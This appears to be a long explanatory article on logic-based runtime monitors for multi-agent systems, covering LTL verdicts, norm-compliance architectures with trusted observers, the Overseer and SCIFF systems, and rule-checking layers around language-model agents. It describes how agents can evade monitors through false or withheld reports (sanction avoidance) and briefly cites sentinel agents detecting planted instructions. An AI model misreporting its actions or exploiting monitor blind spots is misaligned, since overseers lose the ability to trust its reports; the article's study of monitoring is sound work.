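# Logic-based monitors and observer agents for multi-agent systems, and rule-checking layers around language models

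## What does it mean to monitor a system of agents?

Monitoring a multi-agent system means watching what a group of interacting programs does while it runs and checking that behavior against rules written beforehand. Researchers took up the problem in the 1990s, when they began to build systems whose parts chose their own actions. They wrote the rules in formal logic so that another program could do the checking. The problem has returned with language-model agents, which use a language model to choose actions and carry them out through tool calls (structured requests to run an outside function, such as issuing a refund). Developers now put rule-checking layers around these agents, which are software that tests a model's inputs, outputs or tool calls against explicit rules. Some use the same logics as the older monitors.

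### Agents and open systems

In this literature, an agent is a program that chooses its own actions and exchanges messages with others. A multi-agent system is a group of interacting agents in which no single program decides what all of them do. Ancona, Briola and colleagues (2016), in *Runtime verification of multiagent systems*, add that each agent has only a limited view of the problem and that the agents do not run in step.

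A shop might handle refunds with four agents. A customer's agent requests a refund. A manager agent sends its approval to a payments agent, which issues the money, and a records agent confirms the payment to the customer. Each of these acts is an event, meaning one observed occurrence. The sequence of events in one run of the shop is a trace, and the part an onlooker has seen so far is a prefix.

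The shop's engineers may not be able to read the code of all four agents, because the customer's agent runs on the customer's own device and the payments agent may belong to another company. A system is open if agents from different builders can join it. Chopra, Artikis and colleagues (2013) describe the participants in such systems as autonomous, heterogeneous and only loosely coupled, and observe that software engineering increasingly has to deal with them.

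Without the code, an observer cannot judge an agent by its internal state. Arcol, a language for messages between agents that France Télécom developed in the early 1990s, nevertheless required an agent to believe something before informing another agent of it. An outsider has no clear way to check this, because few programs label their stored beliefs, and two programs with identical stored beliefs may still act differently if the rest of their code differs. A rule about messages and actions avoids this problem because anyone who sees the messages can work out whether the agents followed it.

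### Checking every run, or checking this one

The two main ways to check a system against a formal rule are model checking and runtime verification. Model checking starts from a model, a precise description of everything the system can do, and examines every possible run before the system starts. Runtime verification examines the system's trace as it runs. An observer collects events and reports them without evaluating them. A monitor compares the reports with the rule and returns a verdict.

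*Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2007) explains that model checking tests whether all of a system's runs are permitted, while runtime verification tests only one run, which is far easier to compute for most logics. Model checking also suffers from state explosion, meaning that a system often has too many possible states for a computer to work through. A monitor usually needs little memory. In the journal version of the paper, Bauer and colleagues generated monitors for a well-known collection of rules from real projects, and almost all of the monitors had fewer than 100 states and transitions.

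Model checking covers every run of a model. If a model of the refund shop passes the check, no run of the modelled shop pays out before approval. The result is only as good as the match between the model and the real agents. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, calls a system a white box when the model reflects the implementation accurately, a gray box when the model leaves things out, and a black box when there is no reliable model. A gray-box model may contain runs that the real system could never produce, so a failed check may point to a fault that does not exist. The refund shop is close to a black box because two of its agents were written elsewhere. Runtime verification still works there because it requires only events. But a clean trace does not show what the payments agent would have done with a different request.

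### Two rules for the refund shop

Suppose the shop wants two rules: no refund before an approval, and a confirmation, sooner or later, after every refund. Both concern order in time, and the usual language for such rules is linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed for reasoning about programs in 1977. An LTL formula is true or false of an infinite sequence of steps. At each step certain basic statements hold, such as "approve" or "refund". The formula joins these with the ordinary connectives ¬ (not), ∨ (or) and → (if … then), and with operators for time:

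- X φ: φ holds at the next step.
- F φ: φ holds now or at some later step ("eventually").
- G φ: φ holds now and at every later step ("always").
- φ U ψ: ψ holds now or at some later step, and φ holds at every step before that ("until").

To keep things simple, let every step carry exactly one event, and let the shop deal with a single order. The first rule is then

(¬refund) W approve

where W stands for "weak until". Specification Patterns' *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, an online catalogue of common rule forms, defines p W q as (G p) ∨ (p U q): either p holds until q does, or p holds for ever and q need never come. The difference matters to a shop that turns requests down. Under the ordinary until, a shop that refused a request and paid nothing would break the rule, simply because no approval ever came. Under the weak until it is in the clear.

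The formula requires nothing more after the first approval, so the payments agent could issue two refunds on one approval without violating it. To rule that out, the shop would have to add G(refund → X((¬refund) W approve)), which requires a new approval after each refund before the next can be issued.

The second rule is

G(refund → F confirm)

or, in words: always, if a refund goes out, a confirmation eventually follows.

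Both formulas work only if approvals can be recognised. That is easy if the manager agent sends a message with a field marked "approve". If it writes "seems fair, go ahead", someone or something has to decide whether those words count as approval. Deciding whether a basic statement in a rule is true of an actual event is called grounding, and it has to happen before the logic can be applied.

### What a finite trace can settle

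LTL is a logic of infinite sequences, and a monitor only ever has a finite prefix. Bauer and colleagues bridge the gap with three verdicts. Given a prefix u and a formula φ, the verdict is

- satisfied, if every infinite continuation of u makes φ true;
- violated, if every infinite continuation of u makes φ false;
- undecided, in all other cases.

They argue that a monitor with only two values would mislead, because it could not distinguish a rule that can no longer be broken from one that the agents have not broken yet. The first two verdicts are permanent because each covers every possible continuation of the events so far, and later events can only narrow those possibilities.

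Here are three runs of the shop, with the verdict on each rule after every event. In the first, all goes well. In the second, the payments agent pays too early. In the third, the customer's agent asks three times and gets no answer.

| Run | Event | (¬refund) W approve | G(refund → F confirm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | request | undecided | undecided |
| 1 | approve | satisfied | undecided |
| 1 | refund | satisfied | undecided |
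| 1 | confirm | satisfied | undecided |
| 2 | request | undecided | undecided |
| 2 | refund | violated | undecided |
| 2 | approve | violated | undecided |
| 2 | confirm | violated | undecided |
| 3 | request | undecided | undecided |
| 3 | request | undecided | undecided |
| 3 | request | undecided | undecided |

The first rule is satisfied if the approval comes before the refund and violated if the refund comes first, so the late approval in the second run does not change the verdict. A machine with three states can check this. It stays in "undecided" until one of the two events occurs, then moves permanently to "satisfied" or "violated". Bauer and colleagues draw the same kind of machine for a rule from C++ programming, that no thread may start before the program has finished initialising. Their formula uses the ordinary until where the shop's uses the weak one, but the verdicts are the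 same. The two versions differ only on a run in which neither event ever happens, and no finite prefix can establish that.

The verdict on the second rule is always "undecided", even in the run where everything went well. After the refund in the first run, a confirmation may come next, or the shop may go on paying refunds for ever and confirm none of them. After the confirmation nothing is outstanding, but the next event could be another refund that nobody ever confirms. In *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) prove that the verdict stays undecided for any rule of this form, using requests and acknowledgements in place of refunds and confirmations. Any prefix can be followed by endless requests, which make the rule false, or by endless acknowledgements, which make it true, so no prefix supports a definite verdict. They conclude that "no run-time monitor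 will ever be useful for this property".

That conclusion seems a little too strong, because a monitor that kept a list of unconfirmed refunds would be useful to the shop's staff even if it could never decide whether the rule had been satisfied or violated. Bauer and colleagues themselves point to a four-valued version of the logic that draws finer distinctions among undecided prefixes, and they think monitoring such rules can still make sense under that version.

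The first rule is a safety property, which means every run that violates it has a finite prefix after which no continuation can satisfy it. The second is a liveness property, which no finite prefix can refute. Monitors can also check some properties that are not safety properties. For example, the first confirmation proves that "a confirmation arrives at some point" (F confirm) is satisfied. Bauer and colleagues call a formula monitorable if every finite prefix can be extended to one that gives a definite verdict. They show that, for some monitorable formulas, there are violating runs that no finite prefix refutes and satisfying runs that no finite prefix proves.

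The shop can avoid the difficulty by setting a deadline. "A confirmation comes within three events of every refund" is G(refund → (X confirm ∨ XX confirm ∨ XXX confirm)), which is a safety property because three events without a confirmation after a refund violate it. For deadlines in minutes rather than events, Bauer and colleagues extend their construction to a timed version of LTL. The shop could also wait until it has closed for good and then judge the complete record, using one of the versions of LTL for finite traces. Amjad and colleagues reject these versions for monitoring, arguing that only the observation is finite, while the behaviour continues.

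### Rules that agents can break

A monitor is needed only if the agents can break the rules. If the shop's payment service accepted a refund order only with an approval attached, the payments agent could not issue a refund before it was approved. Researchers on multi-agent systems use the term regimentation for designs like this, in which agents can do only what the rules allow. The alternative is to leave violations possible, detect them and respond. Rules handled this way are called norms, which are obligations, prohibitions or permissions that an agent is able to violate.

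*The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, by Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre, treats the choice between regimentation and enforcement as part of the wider problem of how a designer gets agents to comply. The paper contrasts enforcement with regimentation, but other authors also use "enforcement" for blocking a forbidden act. Clearer terms are prevention, which stops a forbidden act before it takes effect, and sanctioning, which penalises the act afterwards. Runtime verification in the strict sense only detects violations and leaves the response to others. Sanctioning depends on that detection, because the payments agent can be fined for an early refund only if someone notices it.

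Regimentation does not require access to the agents' code, only control of some point through which the act must pass, and the shop has that control over its own payment service. The drawback is that regimentation leaves no room for discretion. If the manager agent is offline on the day the law entitles a customer to a refund, the regimented shop cannot pay, whereas a shop with a norm can pay and account for it later. A gate also doesn't help with the second rule, because that rule requires a confirmation and a gate can only hold actions back.

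### Where the monitor sits

The simplest arrangement is a single monitor outside all the agents. Engelmann, Panisson and colleagues (2022), in *RV4JaCa*, built one for a system that helps hospital staff allocate beds. A component called the sniffer observes every message between the agents. A second component converts each message into a standard data format and passes it to the monitor, a separate program that checks it against a protocol specifying which messages may follow which. When the monitor finds a violation, a dedicated agent warns the agents involved so that they can try to recover. The working agents contain no checking code, an arrangement that Engelmann and colleagues consider easier to build and maintain. Their rule language also has variables, so a rule can require that whichever agent receives the first message sends the next one back to the sender. Variables would also let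 the refund shop track each order by its number.

Monitoring can also be distributed. Ancona and colleagues describe a progression from one central monitor to several, then to one per agent. Projection makes this possible by deriving a protocol for each group of agents that keeps only the interactions involving that group. In the refund shop, the payments agent receives the approval and issues the refund, so a monitor attached to that agent can check the first rule alone. A monitor attached to the customer's agent would observe the refund but not the approval, and with only part of the interaction it often cannot determine whether the agents followed the rule. Ancona and colleagues leave open how to decide which agents should share a monitor.

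When each agent has its own monitor, designers can build the monitor into the agent. The agent then checks the protocol before it acts and takes only the steps the protocol allows, so it conforms by construction. This is regimentation from within the agent, and it suits a system whose agents all have the same builder. In an open system, the shop cannot install a monitor in the customer's agent or verify the customer's claim to have installed one.

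## Who observed the agents, and why trust their reports?

A monitor outside the agents has only the information it receives. Agents can report their own actions, but this requires a lot of message traffic and changes to programs that other people wrote. It also fails when agents have something to lose, because an agent that has broken a rule then has good reason not to report it. Early designs dealt mainly with the first two problems. Honesty became the central concern later, when researchers turned to contracts between agents with opposed interests.

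### Overhearing a team

*Monitoring Teams by Overhearing* (Kaminka, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) used as its test case a simulated helicopter evacuation of civilians, run by a team of 11 to 20 agents. Four research groups had built the agents for other purposes, and the agents ran on computers in different parts of the United States. In trial runs, the human operators sometimes phoned one another frantically to find out whether the mission was still on course. Regular status reports from 11 agents would have taken about 50,000 messages in a 15-minute run. Reporting only changes would have taken about 2,000, compared with the roughly 100 messages the agents exchanged in their ordinary work.

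Kaminka and his co-authors built a system called Overseer that uses only those 100. It relies on plan recognition, which means inferring what somebody is doing from their visible actions and a list of plans they might be following. The list already existed because the operators had joined the agents into a team by writing a program of about 40 team plans, which specified the order of the plans and the subteam responsible for each. If one transport helicopter announces that it is starting transport operations, Overseer raises its estimate that the whole transport subteam is doing the same. It also raises its estimate that the escort helicopters have begun escorting, because both activities belong to the same larger plan. Silence is also evidence, because a plan is probably still running if the team normally announces its end and has not done so.

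These inferences depend on what the paper calls coherence, the assumption that all members of a team are carrying out the same team plan. Without it, a team of N agents, each with M possible plans, has M^N possible states, or about 4 × 10^17 for 11 agents and 40 plans. Coherence makes the number of possibilities grow only in proportion to M. But because it assumes coherence, Overseer's fastest algorithm cannot represent two teammates who are carrying out different team plans, although extra checks let it detect many such cases.

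The researchers compared Overseer's best guess with the team's true state at 22 to 45 points in each run. When they modelled each agent separately, the guess was right less than 4% of the time. When they added knowledge about teamwork, it was right 84% of the time on average, with 72% in the worst run and 97% in the best. In three runs, they also removed a random tenth of the messages from Overseer's input. Accuracy fell by less than 8% in two of them and by slightly more than 10% in the third. Five human novices, given the same messages on paper and unlimited time, averaged no better than 70% in their best run. The one expert, Kaminka himself, did better than Overseer in one run and worse in two.

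Overseer had used successful runs to learn when to expect messages. Its predictions were less reliable, however, in two runs where agents crashed or stopped responding, which are the kind of runs a supervisor most needs to follow.

Overseer is an observer, not a monitor, because it has no rule to check. Kaminka and colleagues also assume that the agents send truthful messages and do not try to mislead listeners. That assumption is reasonable for a team with a single operator but poor for the refund shop, where one agent works for the customer.

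### Sentinels

Staffan Hägg's sentinels, introduced in 1996, watch for faults. The designer assigns each sentinel one function of the system to protect, such as paying refunds. The sentinel follows the messages among the agents that provide the function, keeps a model of each one, and steps in when an agent's behavior no longer matches its model. A single program therefore observes, judges and responds. In the late 1990s, Mark Klein and Chrysanthos Dellarocas developed the idea into a shared fault-handling service, so that the builder of an ordinary agent would not have to foresee everything that might go wrong in the others.

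Keeping the fault-handling code separate from the working agents makes both easier to write. But one program then monitors all the messages about a function. It can become a bottleneck, and if it crashes, the function loses its protection. The name "sentinel" has since come back into use for monitors of language-model agents. *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes a simulation with 162 synthetic attacks, in which the sentinels detected attempts to plant instructions, pass on fabricated content and extract private data.

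### Observers, monitors and managers

Sentinels were designed to handle agents that break down. Modgil, Oren and colleagues designed an architecture for agents that cheat in *Monitoring Compliance with E-Contracts and Norms* (2015), extending their proposal in *A Framework for Monitoring Agent-Based Normative Systems* (2009). The architecture divides the work that a sentinel does alone among observers, monitors and managers. The managers receive the verdicts and impose the sanctions.

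An observer can be a bank, a website, a person or another program. Before they interact, the working agents choose the observers and agree on which facts will count as keeping or breaking each norm. The monitor never has access to the working agents' internals.

The running example in the paper is a purchase. A supplier notifies a buyer that goods are in stock. Within seven days either the buyer must cancel the order, or the buyer must accept it and the buyer's finance department must pay. If the supplier goes bankrupt, the norm lapses. Modgil and his co-authors write every norm in five parts, and for the purchase these are:

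- **Type:** obligation. The alternative is permission, and a prohibition counts as an obligation not to do something.
- **Activation:** the supplier notifies the buyer, at time T, that the goods are in stock.
- **Condition:** the buyer has cancelled, or the buyer has accepted and the finance department has paid, or no more than seven days have passed since T.
- **Expiration:** the buyer has cancelled, or the buyer has accepted and the finance department has paid, or more than seven days have passed since T, or the supplier is bankrupt.
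- **Target:** the buyer and the finance department.

The condition includes its last clause because nobody has done anything wrong on day 3, when the order is still open. Bankruptcy appears under expiration, not as an exception to the activation, because the supplier might go bankrupt after the notice has gone out.

Software then turns the five parts into a transition network, a diagram of nodes joined by labelled arrows. Its five nodes are the norm's possible states: abstract, activated, violated, not violated and expired. When a supplier sends a stock notice, the monitor copies the network for that order and moves the copy to "activated". Each order has its own copy so that the monitor can track many orders at once. The copy then moves to "not violated" if the condition holds and to "violated" if it does not. It moves to "expired" when the expiration holds. If the copy reaches "expired"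 from "not violated", the agents have fulfilled the obligation.

On day 8 of an unpaid order, the arrow to "violated" is open because the condition has failed, and the arrow to "expired" is open because the time has run out. The algorithm tries the arrow to "violated" first. If it tried the arrow to "expired" first, the unpaid order would expire from "not violated" and the monitor would record it as fulfilled.

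A network can also move back and forth between "violated" and "not violated", as when a driver with a duty to keep left drifts to the right and returns. Unlike the permanent verdicts of Bauer and colleagues, these nodes describe the current state.

Each basic statement on an arrow names an observer and the message that observer must send. The message has no effect if anyone else sends it. In another of the paper's examples, a traffic warden must act if a car is parked on a yellow line between two and three o'clock. A parking attendant reports the car and a calendar reports the time. The parties solve the problem of grounding by agreeing in advance whose report will establish which fact. Other researchers wrote such agreements as expectations about messages, or as commitments from one agent to another.

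### A false "paid"

Suppose the supplier sends the stock notice on day 0 and the buyer accepts on day 5. On day 6 the finance department sends the supplier a message saying it has paid, but it has not. The outcome depends on what the parties agreed would count as payment.

| Day | What happens | Status if the message counts as payment | Status if the bank reports deposits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The supplier sends the stock notice | not violated | not violated |
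| 5 | The buyer accepts | not violated | not violated |
| 6 | The finance department writes "paid" but pays nothing | expired, fulfilled | not violated |
| 8 | The seven days are over | no longer monitored | violated, then expired |

If the false message counts as payment, the finance department escapes any sanction. The message also ends monitoring of the payment, because the monitor discards a network once it expires and will not reopen it when the supplier finds the account empty. Modgil and colleagues call this sanction avoidance. If a deposit in the supplier's account counts as payment and the bank reports deposits, the message has no effect. On day 8 the monitor detects that time has run out without a cancellation or a deposit, and it notifies the manager.

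Requiring a deposit is not enough, because somebody still has to report it. If the parties let the supplier do this, an honest finance department can pay on day 6, the supplier can keep the money without reporting the deposit, and the monitor will again report a violation on day 8. The paper calls this sanction imposition, and the supplier may profit from it.

This kind of cheating works because the monitor treats a missing report as evidence that nothing happened. The paper states this rule in a footnote, and a monitor that has to decide on day 8 needs a rule of this kind. But the rule also means that a lost or late message from an honest bank has the same effect as a dishonest supplier's silence. The monitor has no "undecided" status for a payment that may or may not have arrived.

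### Why believe the bank?

One reason to trust the bank's reports is that the supplier and the finance department both accepted it as observer before either knew how the order would turn out. Modgil and colleagues think agents won't take part without such consent, because an agent that fears an undeserved fine will stay away, and so will one that expects others to cheat it without penalty. A recorded agreement also makes it harder to contest a sanction later, for example in court.

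Agreement does not make the bank's reports true, so the argument for trusting them rests mostly on incentives. *Monitoring and Explanation of Contract Execution* (Meneguzzi, Modgil and colleagues, 2009) contrasts a bank with the two parties to a sale, either of whom may gain by misreporting a payment. A bank that serves both and has no stake in the order gains nothing from a false report. But this depends on the circumstances. If the finance department is the bank's largest client, the bank does have something to gain, and nothing in the architecture would detect it.

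Modgil and his co-authors also suggest placing the observers themselves under norms, with monitors and sanctions of their own. Their example is PayPal as an observer of payments on eBay, its owner at the time. Someone trading with eBay might well fear that the two companies would collude, and would trust PayPal more readily if it faced a penalty for misconduct.

PayPal's own reporting could be monitored under a norm that requires it to report every deposit within an hour. But a second monitor can detect a missing report only if it learns of the deposit from another source. The first monitor could have used that source too, and if there isn't one, the new norm goes unchecked.

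The suggestion is still useful, because a source that is too slow or expensive to check every order can be adequate for an occasional audit. A monthly bank statement arrives too late to confirm a payment due on day 7, but it will show whether PayPal failed to report one. An observer that expects audits has less to gain by lying. The regress of checking one source against another ends when the parties accept a record without further checking or go before a judge. The paper does not specify where that point is. It treats the agents' trust as already given and describes their agreements as "declarations of trust".

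Another approach is to rely on several observers instead of trusting one. Modgil and colleagues discuss earlier work by Daskalopulu, Dimitrakos and Maibaum (2002), who assumed that observers make mistakes and combined their reports using subjective logic, a calculus for uncertain opinions, to find the most likely state of a contract. More observers help only to the extent that their errors are independent. If two observers both rely on what the finance department tells them, and the department is wrong, their reports will agree but both will be wrong.

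### The aerospace demonstration

The researchers tried out the architecture on aircraft maintenance. Airlines increasingly pay engine manufacturers to keep them supplied with working engines. The manufacturers send repairs to service sites at airports, which order parts from suppliers, so a late part can put several companies in breach of contract. The software company Lost Wax sold a simulator for such arrangements, and the researchers built a simplified version in which every company was an agent.

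In the 2015 account, the contract gives the service site seven days to repair an engine, forbids it to buy parts from one manufacturer and permits it to buy from another. In the demonstration, one minute stands for one day, and the repair order arrives at 13:00. In the first run, a message at 13:04 announces the repair, and the monitor reports the obligation as fulfilled. In the second, no such message has appeared by 13:08, and the monitor reports a violation. Two more runs test the rules on parts. The monitor reached the intended result in all four runs.

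The status of the repair, though, depends on a message from the service site, which owes the repair and could announce one it never made. Modgil and colleagues point this out and call the choice "unwise". The demonstration therefore has the weakness that trusted observers are meant to remove. Its single observer relayed every message faithfully, and no agent lied. The four runs show that the networks change state correctly when the reports are correct. They do not test how the system copes with a corrupt observer, a lost message or a dispute over who should observe.

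Meneguzzi and colleagues used a similar simulation to find out why violations happen. In one scenario, the service site orders a part from a permitted supplier but still misses its deadline. At first the monitor could show only that the request had arrived, the site had ordered a part, and seven days had passed without a repair. The contract did not regulate bidding or delivery, so nobody was reporting on them. The researchers added networks for those steps purely to collect explanations, and classed these networks as permissions, which agents cannot violate. The monitor could then trace the late repair back through the order and the supplier's bid.

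In a second scenario, one permitted supplier expected delays, the other had no stock, and the contract prohibited using the third. After seeing this in the explanation, a designer could relax the prohibition for such emergencies, and the engine was ready on time. Here the monitor helped improve the contract before anyone signed it, which requires much less trust than deciding who pays a fine. The explanations still depend on the monitor being able to observe everything relevant.

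Even a demonstration on this scale went further than most work of the period. In *Normative Monitoring: Semantics and Implementation*, Alvarez-Napagao, Aldewereld and colleagues (2011) observed that most frameworks for norms did not properly implement the step from raw events to institutional facts, such as from a transfer of money to "the buyer has paid". Modgil and colleagues reviewed contract monitoring and found that researchers had given much more attention to the language of contracts than to the architecture around the monitor. Many designs simply assumed a single independent intermediary that everyone trusted and that could gather all the information it needed.

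### After the violation

In the architecture described so far, a manager that receives a report of a violation imposes a sanction. Suppose a driverless taxi exceeds the speed limit because its passenger is having a medical emergency. The observers report the speed correctly and the monitor correctly finds a violation, yet few people would want to fine the taxi.

In *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) propose to separate detecting a violation from judging why it happened. They call intentional violations disobedience, which they divide into four kinds and distinguish from unintentional violations.

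| Kind | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Unintentional | An agent does not know that the norm exists | A milder response, and clearer information about the norms |
| Direct | A taxi speeds on an empty road to save time | A sanction, and an audit that may improve monitoring |
| Exception | A taxi speeds because its passenger needs urgent care | The breach stays on record, but the sanction is waived or reduced |
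| Civil disobedience | Activists post banned images that help people check for breast cancer, and accept the bans | A sanction, and a record of the protest for those who review the norm |
| Trolling | A car always speeds because its owner wants to show that fines do not matter | A sanction, and no part in the review of norms |

The procedure has three stages: monitoring, classification and response. The monitor works out which norms applied and which the agent breached. It attaches the evidence, the agent's account of events and any argument the agent offers. If the agent offers a justification, the institution checks it and decides whether its enforcement policy allows a waiver. A remaining breach is classed as unintentional if the agent has a valid excuse. Civil disobedience requires a public declaration, an explanation, a stated aim of reform and a readiness to accept the penalty. To count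 as a troll, an agent must publicise the breach, offer no reasons and show signs of wanting the sanction. Any other remaining breach is direct disobedience, including any for which the agent's account does not hold up.

The enforcement policy is separate from the norms, so waiving a penalty doesn't change the rule or hide the breach. If the refund shop's payments agent paid without approval because the manager agent was offline, the monitor would report a violation and the shop could waive the penalty. If the record shows the same waiver every week, the shop can reconsider its rule.

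The agent's argument is hard to check. Slavkovik and colleagues require at least that it be relevant to the breach, agree with the recorded account and not conflict with reliable evidence. The shop can check "the manager was offline" against its logs. But an agent that gives a reason only it could know will pass this test whenever no evidence contradicts it, and it then needs only a policy that allows the waiver. In Modgil and colleagues' design, trusted observers kept the parties from supplying the facts on which their own cases depended, but a system that considers reasons has to accept some of those facts from the parties.

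Slavkovik and her co-authors have not implemented the procedure. They argue that they would have learned no more about its weaknesses from building a toy system in a narrow domain than from analysis on paper. They also assume an institution that makes no mistakes, and leave the right to contest its decisions to future work.

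## How did logic programs check agents' conduct?

In 2003, researchers at the universities of Bologna and Ferrara developed SCIFF, a checker that compares messages between agents with written rules. They built it for SOCS, a European project on societies of agents, and proved that its verdicts follow from the rules. The rules refer only to messages and other visible events. Alberti explains in *A Computational Logic-based System for Specification and Verification of Agent Interaction* that nobody can predict or enforce what agents in an open system will do, so a checker has to work with hypotheses about their behavior. SCIFF uses a logic program to form these hypotheses, a kind of reasoning called abduction.

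### Reasoning to a hypothesis

A logic program consists of facts and if–then rules. The refund shop might store the facts bought(17) and faulty(17) about order 17, together with the rule

refundable(Order) ← bought(Order), faulty(Order)

The arrow means "if", the comma means "and", and a capital letter marks a variable. To check whether refundable(17) is true, the computer replaces Order with 17 and looks for the two facts. This is deduction, which derives conclusions from what is known.

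Abduction is reasoning from an observation to a possible explanation. Alberti, Gavanelli and Lamma, in *The CHR-based Implementation of the SCIFF Abductive System*, use the example of a patient with a headache. Their program has three rules, which give flu, migraine and meningitis as possible causes. None is a known fact, but the program may assume any of them, subject to integrity constraints. One constraint accepts flu only if the patient's temperature is below 39°C.

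In general, abduction starts from a program P, an observation G and a set of integrity constraints IC. It looks for a set of assumptions Δ such that

P ∪ Δ ⊨ G and P ∪ Δ ⊨ IC

which means that the observation and the constraints both follow from the program once the assumptions are added. In SCIFF, the assumptions are about what agents should do, and later events confirm or refute them.

### From a request to an expectation

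Chesani (2007), in *Specification, Execution and Verification of Interaction Protocols*, describes three kinds of statement:

- H(event, time): the event happened at that time.
- E(event, time): the event should happen at that time.
- EN(event, time): the event should not happen at that time.

If the time is a variable, one matching event fulfils E, whereas EN rules out the event at every time the variable could stand for.

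Integrity constraints connect events to expectations. Suppose the shop's manager agent must answer each refund request within five minutes, by approving or refusing it:

H(request(Order), T) ∧ deadline(D) → [E(approve(Order), T1) ∧ T < T1 ≤ T + D] ∨ [E(refuse(Order), T2) ∧ T < T2 ≤ T + D]

The number of minutes is in a separate fact, deadline(5), so the shop can change it without rewriting the constraint. A full version would also name the sender and receiver of each message. Otherwise the customer's agent could approve its own refund. A second constraint stops the manager from giving both answers:

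H(approve(Order), T) → EN(refuse(Order), T3)

Here are three runs for order 17.

| Run | Minute | Event | Expectations afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | request | approval or refusal by minute 5: pending |
| 1 | 3 | approve | approval: fulfilled; no refusal: pending |
| 1 | 9 | the shop closes the record | both fulfilled |
| 2 | 0 | request | approval or refusal by minute 5: pending |
| 2 | 3 | approve | approval: fulfilled; no refusal: pending |
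| 2 | 4 | refuse | no refusal: violated |
| 3 | 0 | request | approval or refusal by minute 5: pending |
| 3 | 6 | none | approval or refusal by minute 5: violated |

After the request, SCIFF builds a tree with one branch for each permitted answer. The run complies with the rules if at least one branch ends with every expectation fulfilled. In the first run, the ban on refusing stays pending until the shop closes the record, because a refusal could still arrive. In the second run, the refusal fulfils the expectation on the "refuse" branch, but that branch fails too because the earlier approval ruled out a refusal.

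Events that are neither expected nor forbidden don't affect the verdict. If the customer's agent thanks the manager, the run still complies. Chesani contrasts this with TCP, the protocol that opens connections on the internet. TCP lists the messages allowed at each stage, and most implementations reset the connection when any other message arrives.

### What the researchers proved

A record complies if some set of expectations satisfies every constraint, contains no contradiction and matches the events. Alberti, Chesani and colleagues (2008), in *Verifiable agent interaction in abductive logic programming*, present three results that connect this definition to the search SCIFF carries out. Chesani's thesis gives the conditions:

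- **Soundness:** if the search succeeds on a closed record, the record complies. If the record is still open, success shows only that compliance is achievable.
- **Completeness:** if a suitable set of expectations exists, the search has a successful branch, and the expectations on that branch all belong to the set. The theorem covers goals without variables.
- **Termination:** the search ends if the rules are acyclic. This means that somebody could number the statements so that each step of reasoning leads to a lower number, with a limit on how high the numbers start. The record must also be finite, and SCIFF must finish with each event before it takes in the next. Once the record closes, it must deal first with conditions about events that never happened.

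Together, the results mean that if the search ends without a successful branch, an agent has broken a rule. They do not cover errors in the record, so a missing message can still lead to a false report of a violation, as it can in Modgil and colleagues' design.

### SOCS-SI in use

In *A demonstration of SOCS-SI*, Alberti, Chesani and colleagues present a tool built around SCIFF. The user loads one file of constraints and one of background facts, then chooses a source of events, which can be the keyboard, a log file or a program that observes the network. The screen shows each agent's pending, fulfilled and violated expectations in different colours. If a check fails, the user can open each failed branch of the tree to see the cause.

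Chesani timed SCIFF and SOCS-SI on a PC with a 2 GHz Pentium IV processor and 512 MB of memory. For a protocol in which every question needs an answer, SCIFF alone took 0.76 seconds to check 100 messages, 12 seconds for 1,000 and 259 seconds for 5,000. SOCS-SI, slowed by its graphical interface, took 82 seconds for 400 messages and could not complete the test with 1,000.

SCIFF can take much longer to establish a violation than compliance, because it has to rule out every branch. Chesani tested this with an auction in which the auctioneer must tell each bidder whether it has won or lost. One form of the rule had separate expectations for "win" and "lose". The other had a single expectation with a variable for the result, and ran on a version of SCIFF that skips some unnecessary branches.

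| Auction | Separate expectations | Single expectation, fewer branches |
|---|---|---|
| 50 bidders, all told the result | 21 s | 30 s |
| 4 bidders, one not told | 55 s | 0 s |
| 5 bidders, one not told | no answer after several minutes | 0 s |
| 50 bidders, one not told | not tried | 26 s |

The two versions of the rule allow the same conduct, so an author who knew only what the rules meant could not tell that one of them was unusable. Later work made SCIFF faster. Alberti, Gavanelli and Lamma report that one auction test took 2.27 seconds with the 2005 version of SCIFF and 0.37 seconds with the 2011 version.

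In the most practical case study, some mobile phones were overloading a telephone company's server by repeating the opening message of a TCP connection before the server had time to reply. The TCP standard allows repeats but sets no minimum interval between them, so the researchers added a constraint that forbade a repeat within one second. They ran SOCS-SI on the company's logs, confirmed its engineers' suspicions, and identified the phones responsible. The company then used the results to set a minimum interval.

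Another of Chesani's examples shows how easily a rule's author can leave something out. An online seller must reject orders from banned countries but accepts one. Chesani writes that SCIFF detects a violation as soon as the acceptance arrives, because it was not expected. But under the thesis's definitions, an unexpected event is not a violation. No constraint in the example forbids the acceptance, and the expected rejection has no deadline, so SCIFF should detect a violation only when the record closes without a rejection. To catch the acceptance immediately, the rule's author would have to add a constraint that forbids accepting such orders.

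### Testing the protocol itself

SCIFF can show that agents followed a protocol, even a flawed one. An extension called g-SCIFF searches for flaws in the protocol before any agent runs. It uses the same constraints, but whenever they produce a positive expectation, it assumes that a matching event happens, and so generates records that comply with the protocol. To test a property, the designer uses g-SCIFF to search for a compliant record in which the property fails. This requires only the rules of the protocol, while model checking, which is used for similar questions, usually requires a model of the agents.

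Alberti and Chesani both apply g-SCIFF to the 1978 Needham–Schroeder protocol, which is meant to let two parties confirm each other's identity. Alice encrypts a secret number and her name so that only Bob can read them. Bob returns her number with one of his own, encrypted so that only Alice can read them. Alice then returns Bob's number, encrypted for Bob. Each seems to have proof of the other's identity, because nobody else could have read the numbers.

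In 1995, Gavin Lowe discovered an attack on the protocol. Suppose Alice starts a conversation with Ivan, who is dishonest. Ivan decrypts her message, encrypts its contents for Bob and sends them on as if he were Alice. He can't read Bob's reply, so he forwards it to Alice. She takes it for Ivan's reply, decrypts it and sends Bob's number back to Ivan. Ivan passes the number to Bob, who now believes he is talking to Alice. g-SCIFF generated this attack from the rules of the protocol and rules for what an intruder can decrypt. Because g-SCIFF generates only records that comply with the rules it is given, SCIFF would find no violation if the same messages appeared in a live system.

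### Expectations as obligations

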